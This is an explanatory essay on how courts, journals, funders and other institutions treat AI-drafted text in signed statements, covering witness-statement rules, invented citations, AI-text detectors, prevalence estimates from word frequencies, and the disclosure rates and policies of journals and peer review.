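# How institutions treat AI-drafted text in signed statements, reports and attestations

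## What a signature on a document promises

Many documents carry weight because a named person signs them. A court treats a witness statement as evidence because the witness has signed it, and a bank lends against a valuation because a surveyor will answer for the figure. By signing, the person attests that something is true or took place, and others have a right to rely on that attestation. The signer answers for the document, whoever or whatever drafted it.

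Generative AI, software that produces new text from a prompt, recording or other input, can now draft nearly all of these documents in minutes. Journals, universities, courts, police forces, hospitals and employers have had to decide what they still want a signature to mean, and they have made quite different rules.

A signature does not always have to be written by the person it names. *Whether the President May Sign a Bill* (2005), from the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, traces to English cases of the 1600s the principle that a person can sign by someone else's hand. It concludes that a president may have a subordinate apply the presidential signature with an autopen, a machine that reproduces signatures, so long as the president personally decides to approve the bill. Barack Obama had a bill signed this way while abroad in 2011. But in 2022, buyers who had paid $599 for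 "hand-signed" copies of a Bob Dylan book discovered that an autopen had signed them, and Dylan apologised. The autopen mattered to them because they had paid for Dylan to sign the books himself. *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling* (Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour, 2026) discusses both the Obama and Dylan episodes.

### Testimony, opinion and authorship

Most of the signatures that institutions ask for make one or more of three promises: "I saw or know this" (testimony), "this is my professional judgement" (an opinion or certificate), and "this is my work" (authorship). Suppose someone types a few notes into a chatbot, "crack, rear wall, digging next door, spring", and gets back this paragraph:

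> The crack in the rear wall runs from the kitchen window to the eaves. It was not there in March. It appeared within weeks of the excavation next door, and the most likely cause is movement in the foundations.

The homeowner signs the chatbot's draft as a witness statement in a claim against her neighbour. She had mentioned spring in her notes, but the chatbot wrote March. She may leave that in, and after reading it a few times she may sincerely remember it. *Practice Direction 57AC*, the rule for trial witness statements in the business courts of England and Wales, is meant to prevent this. The witness must confirm that the statement contains "only my personal knowledge and recollection, in my own words". Her lawyers may draft it, but only from the record of what she told them. If they find a gap, they must ask her a non-leading question and may not propose content for her to approve. The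 chatbot did what the lawyers may not do when it filled in "March". The sentence about foundations doesn't belong in her statement either, because she has no personal knowledge of the cause.

A surveyor could sign the same paragraph with far less concern about its wording, because nobody relies on a surveyor for original phrasing. Her signature is false if she never visited, never considered a failed lintel, or would have written "possible" where the draft has "most likely". If she inspected the wall and agrees with every sentence, the reader has lost little. The risk is that she reads a plausible conclusion before she inspects the wall.

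If a building studies student submits the paragraph as coursework, the signature can be false even when every sentence is correct and the student has checked each one. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour point out that teachers value an essay both as evidence of what a student knows and because the student learns by writing it. Checking an AI draft does not fully provide either the evidence or the learning. An oral exam might restore the evidence, but it would not give the student practice in building and revising an argument.

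A single document often combines these promises. Expert witnesses in England sign a statement, published by the Ministry of Justice, that separates facts "within my own knowledge" from "my true and complete professional opinions", and anyone who makes a false statement in it without an honest belief in its truth risks proceedings for contempt of court. People who sign the general form in the Ministry's *Practice Direction 22*, used for claims and applications, promise only that they believe the stated facts are true.

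### What is old about drafting for others, and what is new

Secretaries have long written letters for their managers to sign. Junior staff draft opinions for partners, ghostwriters produce memoirs, and lawyers write up what witnesses tell them. This practice caused problems well before AI. In *Factual Witness Evidence in Trials before the Business & Property Courts* (2019), the Witness Evidence Working Group, a panel of English judges and lawyers, complained that numerous rounds of polishing left statements "far from the witness's own words", and warned that repeatedly retelling a story may corrupt the memory of it. Signing without checking also predates AI. In 2012 the five largest US mortgage servicers agreed to a settlement worth up to $25 billion, after investigators found that they had routinely signed foreclosure papers without knowing whether the facts in them were correct.

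One difference between a chatbot's draft and a junior employee's is that nobody has vouched for the chatbot's before it reaches the signer. A junior surveyor who writes "not there in March" presumably has a photograph or a tenant's word for it, and her employer can ask her which. *Chatting with Bots* (2024), a philosophical paper on whether chatbots can assert anything, contrasts ordinary chatbot use with speaking through a proxy. A proxy has a principal, the person whose assertion it is, and a typical chatbot exchange has no clear candidate for that role. The exception is an organisation that deploys a system to speak for it and endorses the output in advance, as a police department might. The text then has a principal, but one who has vouched for it without reading it.

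The most visible result of using text that no one has vouched for is the invented citation, an AI-generated reference to a source that does not exist or does not support the claim. Such references seldom look absurd. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, gives an example with a real title and the correct venue in which every listed author is wrong, though all are prominent in the field. According to *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), invented citations usually combine parts of real references into a publication that never existed, which is why they pass a quick look.

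Fabricated references are easy to miscount. An earlier version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* put their rate in 50 AI survey papers at 17%. A check against the source files lowered it to about 0.14%, and the rest turned out to be errors in extracting and classifying citations. Larger audits still show a steep rise. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) checked 111 million references across four research archives and conservatively estimated 146,932 invented ones in 2025 alone. In biomedicine, one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023 and one in 277 did in early 2026, according to a study by Topaz and colleagues summarised in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). These counts leave out real sources that don't support the claims they are cited for, which are harder to catch because someone has to read them.

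An invented citation in a signed document also suggests that the signer did not look the source up. People do defer to machine output that seems confident. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside ratings that they believed came from an AI product. When the rating was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists, and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions that the AI system was simulated, and it found no study that directly tests whether fluent generated text makes people more likely to defer.

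Review by the signer still catches many errors. *For the Record*, a review of voice technology in clinical notes, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% once people had corrected notes made by speech recognition. The errors that reviewers miss are more often omissions, since nothing on the page prompts them to look for what the draft left out. A high volume of drafts makes this worse. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, argues that when reviewers have more to check than they can manage, they go on approving at the same rate and the approval becomes a formality. The paper doesn't measure this effect, but the case of the mortgage servicers fits the argument well.

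### Five kinds of rule

Institutions have mostly answered with one of five kinds of rule, or some combination of them.

| Rule | What the signer must do | How a breach could come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Keep AI out of the document, or out of specified parts of it | A detector score, leftover chatbot phrases, an admission, or questions the signer cannot answer |
| Non-use declaration | Sign a statement that AI did not produce or shape the content | The same ways as for a ban, except that the signer has now also made a false statement |
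| AI-use disclosure | State in or with the document that they used AI, and sometimes how | Someone finds signs of AI in a document that discloses none |
| Responsibility rule | Answer for every word, with no duty to say whether AI wrote any of it | Someone finds an error, such as an invented citation |
| Record-keeping rule | Keep the AI draft, or a log of who used the tool and changed the text | An auditor asks for the record and it is missing, or does not match the document |

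Any of these may reach only substantive content, meaning what a document asserts, and leave spelling, layout and transcription alone.

Bans, non-use declarations and disclosure rules all concern how a text was written, which the finished text may not show. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that nobody can enforce a duty to disclose unless there is some way to verify this, and that otherwise reviewers have to treat every submission as possibly AI-written, including those that people wrote themselves.

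A responsibility rule avoids this difficulty because it concerns only the text. It suits the surveyor well but does almost nothing in the student's case, since the coursework may contain no errors. It comes too late for the homeowner if the draft has already changed what she remembers.

Some systems record how a document was written. *Humanly* (2026) describes a writing environment that logs typing, pasting and AI help under 27 labels and issues a certificate with a digital seal. *ClawXiv* (2026) proposes storing the AI draft of a research paper as a layer that nobody can alter, with each human edit signed on top. If the human made only small corrections, the final signature counts as approval, not as a claim of authorship. The paper acknowledges that when a person lightly paraphrases an AI passage, the record shows the change but does not flag it as a question of attribution. English lawyers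 already have to keep dated notes of the interviews behind a witness statement, whether or not they use AI.

### Detecting AI in one document, and estimating it across thousands

An AI-text detector is software that estimates whether a passage came from an AI. It compares the passage with patterns learned from large collections of human and machine writing, and returns a score or a label such as "human", "mixed" or "AI". Word-frequency methods estimate what share of thousands of texts AI has touched, "without labelling any document", as *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) puts it. They measure how often certain words appear, use the years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to estimate how often those words would have appeared anyway, and calculate the share from the excess. These methods can be sound where a detector errs. A detector may flag someone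 who happens to write in the style that AI favours, and that person may be accused of using AI. But people like that were writing before 2022 too, so the word-frequency baseline already includes them.

Early AI detectors deserved their poor reputation. *Flow-by-Flow* recounts that widely used ones labelled more than half of a set of essays by non-native English writers as AI-generated. The best current tools do much better on clear cases. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors and general AI models on 9,687 English texts known to be written by people. The commercial detector Pangram flagged none of them and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one, and each caught 97% of wholly AI-written texts.

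Texts that mix human and AI work remain hard to classify. Where a person had the ideas and a model wrote or polished the prose, the best model in the same study, Claude Fable 5.2, identified the prose correctly 81% of the time. Part of the shortfall arises because some of the test data count a text as AI prose after an edit to about 2% of its words. The same model attributed the ideas to a human in 99% of these cases, whereas ordinary detector scores do not separate ideas from prose. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, ran an earlier version of Pangram and GPTZero on research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and neither flagged any. After a model reworked the style of those abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. The flags correctly indicated that a machine had changed the wording, but they did not show whose analysis it was. Software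 that disguises AI text brought the detection rate below 4%, so a clean score is also weak evidence that no AI was used.

Whether a text is flagged as AI-written depends largely on where an institution draws the line. On essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT existed, *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very few false alarms when only an "AI" label counts, and about ten times as many from GPTZero when "mixed" labels and lower-confidence results count too. In *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) recorded every edit and prompt behind more than 350 texts and showed that the same text, with the same history, can be acceptable under one definition of AI text and not under another. Even a perfect detector would mainly show who wrote the text, not whether the signer has first-hand knowledge of what it says. A witness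 who typed every word of her statement may have got a date from her lawyer, and a surveyor may have spent the whole morning inspecting a wall before having AI write the report.

The arithmetic of the word-frequency approach is simple enough to follow. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, take the word "these". Its trend from 2018 to 2022 predicts that 33% of biomedical abstracts would contain it in December 2025. In fact 50% did. Let β be the share of abstracts that AI has touched, q the observed frequency, and p_human and p_AI the word's frequency in untouched and AI-touched abstracts. Then

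q = (1 − β) · p_human + β · p_AI

Nobody can observe p_AI, but it cannot exceed 1, so β must be at least (q − p_human) / (1 − p_human). Here that is 0.17 / 0.67, or about 25%. Counting abstracts that contain any word from a well-chosen set pushes p_AI close to 1, which brings the lower bound close to the true share. In simulations, the method came within two percentage points of the true share. For December 2025, it gives 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers. These estimates don't help identify particular papers, because about two thirds of the abstracts containing "these" would have contained it anyway.

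The full-paper figure needs more caution than the one for abstracts. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) applied the same estimator to full astronomy papers, and the estimator failed a null test by finding a signal in words with no link to AI. Papers had grown longer over the decade, and a longer paper is more likely to contain any given word. Correcting for length raised the estimated AI share from 47% to more than half. Holzwarth and colleagues ran their method on random 255-word passages, which removes the length problem, and found 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections. People may also pick up words typical of AI, or avoid them on purpose, and either habit would make the pre-2022 baseline less reliable each year.

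In another method, researchers have a model write comparison texts and then find the mixture of human and AI wording that best fits the real collection, as *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) does for peer reviews. The result can depend heavily on the prompts and models they choose. Holzwarth and colleagues note that two such studies of the same computer-science abstracts from early 2024 gave estimates of 35% and 18%.

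The ten cases that follow are journal articles; peer reviews; university declarations and references; lawyers' court filings; witness statements and expert reports; police reports; medical notes; signed opinions of surveyors, engineers and accountants; consultants' and official reports; and letters and messages between employers and their workers or job applicants.

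## Journal articles: who counts as an author and what must be declared

The names at the head of a research article serve as its signatures. Most medical journals take their definition of an author from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* requires an author to meet four conditions: to have contributed substantially to the design of the work or to the acquisition, analysis or interpretation of its data; to have drafted the article or reviewed it critically for important intellectual content; to have approved the final version; and to have agreed to be accountable for every aspect of the work, so that any question about its accuracy is investigated.

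An author can meet these conditions without having written any of the text. A cardiologist who designed a trial and then criticised a colleague's draft qualifies. A professional medical writer who only turned the results into prose does not, and ICMJE lists writing assistance, language editing and proofreading as contributions to acknowledge instead. People who sign a medical paper as authors promise that they did the research, read the article and will answer for it. Students promise that they composed their coursework themselves, so medical authorship leaves more room for AI drafting.

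### Why journals refuse to list software as an author

In early 2023, *Nature* reported that research papers had listed ChatGPT as an author and that many scientists disapproved. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) cites that report among the concerns that led journals to write rules. During 2023, ICMJE and the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct, excluded AI from authorship and asked researchers to declare its use.

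A chatbot that analysed the data and drafted the discussion would arguably meet ICMJE's conditions on contribution and drafting, but it could not approve a final version or agree to be accountable. ICMJE excludes chatbots from authorship because they "cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work". Univalle's *Artificial Intelligence Generated Content*, the policy of a dentistry journal at a Colombian university, follows COPE's position and adds that software has no legal standing and cannot hold or assign copyright. It therefore could not sign a publishing agreement.

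Journals largely agree that an AI cannot be an author. *Endorsement of artificial intelligence guidelines across leading endocrinology journals* examined 100 journals and found that 84 had guidance on AI. Of these, 78 prohibited AI authors, six did not address the point and none allowed them. He and Bu mention one exception, a 2025 Stanford conference for research by AI agents, which required an AI to be listed as first author. ICMJE's objection applies there too, because only a person can be held to account for an error in such a paper.

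Because journals refuse to accept software as an author, the human authors answer for everything it wrote, as they would under a pure responsibility rule. Most journals have also added a disclosure rule, and the difficulties start with that rule.

### What authors must declare

In January 2026 ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI, Section V, to its recommendations, with separate parts for authors, reviewers and editors. Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, a journal should require authors to state at submission whether they used AI-assisted technology, such as a chatbot or an image creator, in producing the work. Authors who did must describe how in both the cover letter and the article. In the article, they should report writing help in the acknowledgements, and any use for data collection, analysis or figure generation in the methods. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*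 adds that users should name the tool and its purpose.

Authors who disclose AI use remain fully responsible for their work. They must review and edit what the AI produced, be able to assert that neither the text nor the images contain plagiarism, and give full citations for quoted material. They may not cite AI-generated material as a primary source. Failing to disclose "may be construed as misconduct in some circumstances". Since the recommendations permit most uses of AI, an author is more likely to get into trouble for hiding AI use than for the use itself. ICMJE's *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* advises editors to ask authors about AI use and to be aware that some may not answer honestly.

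The JAMA Network, the American Medical Association's family of journals, went further in August 2026. According to RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026), its new policy combines bans with disclosure:

- Authors may not use AI to generate or format references, to draft opinion pieces, letters to the editor or online comments, or to create or alter clinical images outside a disclosed research method.
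- They may use it to prepare a manuscript, search the literature or translate, provided that they disclose the software's name, version and manufacturer, the dates of use, and how and where they applied it. They must also confirm that they take full responsibility for the result.
- They may use it to check grammar and spelling without saying so.

NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026) reports that the JAMA Network's policy keeps authors responsible for all content, whether people or software produced it.

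Editors had seen more invented citations, and a surge of letters and opinion pieces from authors with no expertise in the topic. There is some independent evidence that AI use is more common in opinion writing. In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial detector over 7,251 articles from *JAMA Network Open*, and it flagged 6.7% of invited commentaries against 2.2% of original research. But a ban on AI in letters is as hard to enforce as other bans on AI text. The ban on AI-generated references is easier to enforce, at least in part, because an editor can check whether each reference exists.

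### What published papers disclose

He and Bu tried to measure what such policies achieve. In January 2025 they collected author instructions from 5,114 journals in the top quarter of their fields by citation impact, and classified the instructions with the help of language models. About 70% of the journals had a policy on AI. Disclosure was required at 3,556 journals, while 27 banned AI and two allowed it without requiring disclosure. He and Bu found no policy at the other 1,529. By October 2025, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

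The researchers then estimated how much AI had contributed to about 5.2 million abstracts published between January 2021 and June 2025. They fitted a mixture of human and AI vocabulary to the adjectives in the pooled abstracts of each group of journals. In outline, if P(w) is how often human writers use the adjective w, Q(w) how often AI does, and n(w) the number of times it occurs in the pool, the method picks the share α that maximises

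log L(α) = Σ n(w) · log[(1 − α) · P(w) + α · Q(w)]

α, the estimated share of text written or modified by AI, rises when an adjective that AI favours becomes much more common. He and Bu found no significant difference in the growth of α between journals with and without AI policies. It rose similarly in both groups from 2023. Three other methods showed similar trends: a count of 110 words typical of AI, a comparison with word frequencies from before ChatGPT, and a commercial detector applied to 30 abstracts a month.

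This result is easy to overinterpret. Only 27 of the journals prohibited AI, and of those that required disclosure, 96.8% expressly allowed AI for writing and editing. A rule that permits AI use as long as it is disclosed gives authors no reason to use it less, and He and Bu accept that preventing use may not be the purpose of such policies. They also had no dates for the policies, so some journals may have adopted theirs after the papers in the sample appeared.

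The method also cannot distinguish an author who had a chatbot correct her English from one who had it write the abstract, so it cannot show whether a rule that allows only polishing is working. It may mistake formulaic technical prose or the habits of non-native English writers for AI, and it can miss AI text if authors have removed the obvious signs. Gray (2025) recounts in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* that several distinctive words stopped spreading or became rarer in spring 2024, just after researchers had publicised them as marks of AI.

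He and Bu's evidence on disclosure is more relevant to what the policies require. They searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, about 0.1%, disclosed in the methods or acknowledgements that AI had helped with the writing. Only 0.01% of papers did so in early 2023, but the rate had reached 0.43% by the first quarter of 2025. For that quarter, they calculate that there were about 40 papers with statistical signs of AI for each one that disclosed it. The figure of 40 is loose because α describes the pooled wording of many abstracts and is not a count of papers. The disclosure count may also be somewhat low, because many journals ask for a separate declaration just before the reference list, and a search of the methods and acknowledgements could miss some of these.

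About two thirds of the papers with AI disclosures appeared in journals with AI policies, and about 70% of the journals had such a policy. If a similar share of all papers appeared in those journals, the policies made no visible difference to whether authors disclosed. With 76 disclosures, a modest effect could easily go unnoticed.

Other counts of disclosures are also low. Wolfrath and colleagues found that 15 of their 7,251 articles (0.2%) acknowledged a language model's help with the writing. The AI detector flagged 195 articles, but only six of them carried a disclosure. It flagged 11.3% of all the articles from March 2025, the last month studied. Before generative AI was in common use, it flagged up to 2.2% of each month's articles, presumably in error, but false alarms at that rate would account for only a small part of the 11.3%. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements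 in Medical Education Journals* reports disclosures in 51 of 2,046 empirical articles.

### Putting the question to every author

Instructions on a web page are easy to miss, and some publishers now ask about AI use on the submission form. BMJ Group made the question compulsory in April 2024, and *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026) counts the answers at 49 of the group's journals. The JAMA Network began asking in August 2023. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* (Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues) gives interim results for 13 of the network's journals, and the final results are in a MedPage Today story reposted in Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026).

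Two large computer science conferences handled AI disclosure differently. The machine learning conference ICLR encouraged authors to add a section on AI use to their 2026 submissions. For 2025 papers, the language processing conference EMNLP let authors disclose AI use either in the text or in a submission checklist. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) extracted the disclosure statements from both in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*.

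| Papers | How authors were to disclose | Papers with a disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Leading journals in all fields, published since 2023 | Mostly an instruction to authors | 76 of 75,172 (0.1%) |
| *JAMA Network Open*, published January 2022 to March 2025 | Compulsory question from August 2023, with a printed acknowledgement | 15 of 7,251 (0.2%) |
| Medical education journals, published | Mostly an instruction to authors | 51 of 2,046 (2.5%) |
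| 13 JAMA Network journals, submitted August 2023 to October 2025 | Compulsory question | 3.3% of more than 105,000 |
| 49 BMJ Group journals, submitted April to November 2024 | Compulsory question | 1,431 of 25,114 (5.7%) |
| EMNLP 2025, accepted | Checklist or main text | 1,290 of 3,216 (40%) |
| ICLR 2026, submitted | Separate section, encouraged | 12,577 of 19,525 (64%) |

The compulsory question seems to bring out more disclosures than an instruction. The BMJ figure covers every kind of AI use, whereas He and Bu counted only help with writing, but this explains little of the difference. In an earlier abstract of the BMJ study, *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, 87% of the disclosing authors reported using AI to improve their writing. That is about 5% of all submissions, compared with 0.43% of published papers in He and Bu's highest quarter.

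In Perlis and colleagues' interim data, authors declared AI use in 4.1% of submissions to *JAMA Network Open*, but Wolfrath and colleagues found it acknowledged in only 0.2% of the journal's published articles. About half of the period Wolfrath and colleagues studied came before the journal began to ask about AI use, but even if all 15 acknowledgements fell in the later half, the published rate would be only about 0.4%. Some of the declared uses were for data analysis, which would not count as help with writing. Across the JAMA Network journals, AI disclosure was also more common in manuscripts rejected or withdrawn before review than in those accepted or sent back for revision. Neither point seems enough to explain a tenfold gap, so many of the declarations authors make on the form seem never to reach readers.

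Even the form probably identifies only a minority of AI users. AlFayyad and colleagues compare their 5.7% disclosure rate with surveys in which 28% to 76% of researchers said they used AI. If those shares held for the manuscripts at BMJ journals, between one in thirteen and one in five users disclosed. But the surveys asked about research in general, and a researcher who uses a chatbot to find papers may not have used it on the manuscript. Perlis told MedPage Today that AI use was "absolutely underreported" and that journals had to trust authors on this as they do with other declarations.

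The BMJ data also suggest that disclosure does not closely track use. The average submission had nearly nine authors. If the form recorded every author's AI use, papers with more authors should disclose it more often, but each extra author lowered the odds of disclosure by about 1%. The submitting author may know only about her own use. Authors from Europe were also more likely to disclose than authors from Asia, although He and Bu's estimates of AI wording rose fastest in non-English-speaking countries, especially China.

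The computer science figures show that many authors will disclose AI use without a compulsory question. Timing cannot explain the gap with medicine, because JAMA Network's rate had reached only 5.97% by October 2025, about when ICLR was receiving its 2026 submissions. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite research finding that people in quantitative and experimental fields are more open to using AI and to saying so. A computer scientist has little to fear from adding a section on AI use when most colleagues' papers have one, but a disclosure stands out in a field where one paper in twenty has it. None of these studies randomly assigned the question, so they cannot separate its effect from the effects of the field, the year or the penalty that authors expect.

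A high disclosure rate does not make the statements informative. Mohapatra and Pruthi found that 96.5% of the ICLR disclosures mentioned editing and only 2.1% mentioned synthetic data, which is generated by a model rather than collected from the world. About 71% of the computer scientists they surveyed wanted disclosures to state that the authors take responsibility, but only 23% of ICLR disclosures and 2% of EMNLP disclosures did so.

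One ICLR statement had everything that the surveyed researchers wanted. It named the tasks, credited the authors with all the ideas and analyses, and ended with a pledge of full responsibility. It appeared word for word in 95 submissions. Mohapatra and Pruthi first suspected that the papers shared authors, but they did not. The detector Pangram classed the statement as AI-generated. The statement may still be true of some of these papers, which account for under 1% of the ICLR disclosures. But a reader learns very little from it about how a particular paper's authors worked, and nobody may have checked the statement before using it to pledge that the AI's text had been checked.

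### Whether polishing needs declaring

Most disclosures concern language, as does most of the disagreement about what authors should disclose. *Recommendations on the Use of AI in Scholarly Communication* (2024), from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), lets editors exempt language polishing as they do spell checkers. It also warns that editors may be unable to tell whether an author edited an AI draft or used AI to edit their own. JAMA Network's 2026 policy exempts grammar and spelling but not "manuscript preparation". ICMJE calls AI grammar correction generally acceptable, but the same passage asks authors to disclose if and how they used AI, with no clear exemption.

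An author who pastes in a paragraph and asks a chatbot to "improve the English" can end up on either side of these lines. If the paragraph says that a drug "was associated with" fewer deaths and the chatbot returns "reduced deaths", the smoother sentence makes a causal claim that the study may not support. The author would probably call this polishing, and so need not mention it at a journal that exempts polishing. Such changes may be small and the author may not notice them, so a rule based on the author's own description of the task will miss the cases that matter most. Gray reports that exempting copyediting is the most widely accepted position but says it is hard to enforce because it leaves the decision to authors. He finds evidence that they conceal or play down their use of AI to generate text, so he wants fuller disclosure.

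Resnik and Hosseini, in the journal *Accountability in Research*, propose a test based on consequences, under which disclosure is mandatory when the use of AI is intentional and substantial. A use is substantial if the author relies on AI to make decisions that directly affect the results, or to generate or analyse content, data or images. The test clearly exempts a spell checker that runs in the background and covers a chatbot that codes interview transcripts. It is less clear for the rewritten drug sentence, where the author wanted only better English but the content changed anyway.

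Researchers themselves disagree about which uses of AI need disclosing. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists to rate AI use in 21 tasks from 1 (no need to disclose) to 5 (always necessary). Generating synthetic data scored 4.02 and proposing hypotheses 3.54. Drafting parts of a paper was rated "sometimes" and editing for readability "rarely". Ratings rose by about half a point when the AI had taken most of the initiative under loose supervision, and fell by nearly as much when the author had closely checked its work. The respondents volunteered for the survey, so they probably hold stronger views than most. By these ratings, most of the thousands of statements at the two conferences reported a use that rarely needs disclosing.

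Mohapatra and Pruthi therefore want journals and conferences to sort tasks into mandatory, recommended and optional disclosure, based on the survey ratings. Readability edits would be optional, and translation, which scored 3.31, would be recommended. An author would not have to mention that a chatbot tidied her prose, but would have to say that it proposed the hypothesis. The scheme would still depend on authors classing their own use honestly, but it would make it harder for them to claim that they did not know what the journal wanted. That matters if the journal can treat non-disclosure as misconduct. Such a claim is easier to make under existing policies, since all four main computing societies have an AI policy but none specifies what details a disclosure must contain.

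### Whether disclosure is worth having

One argument against disclosure is that it doesn't tell a reader whether the paper is right. A fabricated reference is wrong whether or not the paper declares AI use, and a sound analysis is still sound if a chatbot wrote it up. Editors also cannot verify the statement, so on this view a responsibility rule already does everything useful. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) starts from He and Bu's figures, notes that they do not show AI lowering the quality of research, and turns to how people evaluate a model's output before they make claims based on it.

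This argument works well for prose, which readers can judge for themselves, but much less well for work that the finished article does not show. Careful reading will not reveal that a model generated part of a dataset or sorted interview answers into themes, and readers who do not know this cannot ask how the authors checked the model's work. The tasks that Mohapatra and Pruthi's respondents most wanted disclosed are largely of this kind.

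A compulsory question can also be useful when authors answer it badly. Perlis argues that it makes them think, at least briefly, about their responsibility for the content. An author who falsely ticks "no" has made a false statement to the journal, which is easier to act on than a failure to follow an instruction on a website. Mohapatra and Pruthi note that a statement at submission can also protect an author who is later accused of undisclosed or excessive use because of a detector result.

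Others object that disclosure harms the people who comply. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, writes that authors may fear a lower score if a polished manuscript comes with an AI statement. They may also fear that if they submit important data in awkward English, editors will wonder why they did not use AI. Experiments on workplace writing, covered in the section on employers, give some support to the first fear. The JAMA Network figures show more disclosures among manuscripts that were rejected or withdrawn early. The published results are equally consistent with a penalty for disclosure and with weaker manuscripts relying more on AI.

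The burden of disclosure also falls unevenly. In the JAMA Network data, authors from countries where English is not an official language were more likely to disclose. Many of them presumably use AI to do what a native speaker does unaided. When reviewers do not know who the authors are, a note about translation may also reveal that they are not native speakers. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest hiding disclosures of language support until the review is over, which addresses the problem for reviewers but not for editors or readers. Disclosure could also become so common that it no longer singles anyone out, as is already happening at ICLR, but readers would then learn less from it.

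Some authors may fail to disclose AI use because they have forgotten the details, not because they are afraid to. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) describes an experiment in which people did writing and idea-generation tasks with and without AI. A week later they often could not say which ideas and sentences had been their own, and they did worst when they had mixed work done with AI and work done without it. An article can take a year or more and involve many people, so an honest author filling in a form at the end may not remember what the chatbot contributed to the second draft. Journals could ask authors to keep a log as they write, but hardly any of the policies discussed here require one.

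A better form may improve disclosures a little. *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure*, a study of editors at health professions education journals, found that most expect a disclosure to name the tool, state the task it was used for and accept responsibility. In the editors' experience, these basics are often missing or in the wrong place. DAISY is a form that leads authors through questions about each stage of the work and then generates the statement. Ahmetoglu and colleagues had 31 academics write a disclosure with it and without it. The DAISY statements were 127 characters longer on average and met more of the criteria for completeness, and the academics were no less comfortable with them. They preferred a version that let them edit the text afterwards. All 31 had agreed to write a disclosure for the study, so the form may improve the statements of people who already mean to disclose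 without persuading others to.

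## Peer review reports: reviewers who agreed not to use AI

Journals and funders usually ask other researchers in the field to assess articles and projects before publishing or funding them. These reviewers often face stricter rules on AI than authors do, because a chatbot can help write up an article without affecting the research, whereas a review is based only on the reviewer's reading and opinion.

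The reviewer also promises to keep the work confidential. ICMJE's *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process* treats a submitted manuscript as its authors' "private, confidential property" and warns that early disclosure may harm them. Grant applicants have even more at stake, because a competitor could run their proposed experiments first.

A peer review can be considered signed even though authors seldom learn who wrote it, because the editor knows the reviewer's name and chose her for her knowledge of the subject. Authors cannot look up an anonymous reviewer's record or ask how she reached her view, so they depend on the editor having received the expert opinion the journal asked for. Anonymity also spares a careless reviewer the public embarrassment that an author would face over an invented citation.

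### Leaked manuscripts and borrowed judgement

In June 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) banned its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse grant applications or write critiques. NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) bases the ban on confidentiality. A reviewer would have to give a chatbot much of an application's content to get a critique, and nobody can guarantee where that content will end up. Reviewers must sign an agreement that includes the prohibition, though NIH may grant exceptions for accessibility software. The signature has legal weight, and NIH's page on the integrity of peer review quotes the federal law under which anyone who knowingly makes a materially false statement to the government can go to prison for up to five years.

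A companion post, NIH's *Using AI in Peer Review Is a Breach of Confidentiality*, also objects that AI can't replace a reviewer's own judgement. NIH invites reviewers for their "individual expertise and opinion", whereas a model has learned from what people have already published, and NIH fears that AI-written critiques will reduce original thought. The post gives two imaginary examples of what NIH forbids. Dr Hal, daunted by the workload, feeds applications into an AI platform and uses its assessment as the starting point for a critique. Dr Smith reads all the applications but then has a public chatbot write the first drafts of the critiques.

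If Hal and Smith had used a model running on their own computers, which sent nothing out, nobody could accuse them of a leak. This would remove the confidentiality objection, but they would still be relying on borrowed judgement. Hal's critique would still start from a machine's opinion, and Smith would still be tidying up arguments that a chatbot had chosen, even if Smith agreed with all of them.

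The economist Alex Imas argues that borrowed judgement matters even if the criticisms are right. His argument appears in a post about conference reviews by Pangram (2025), the company that sells the detector of that name. In his view, conferences should run the models themselves if models judge papers well enough to replace people, but if they still want human judgement, they cannot accept reviews that contain none. Imas also argues that finding out whether an AI review is any good takes as much effort as reviewing the paper.

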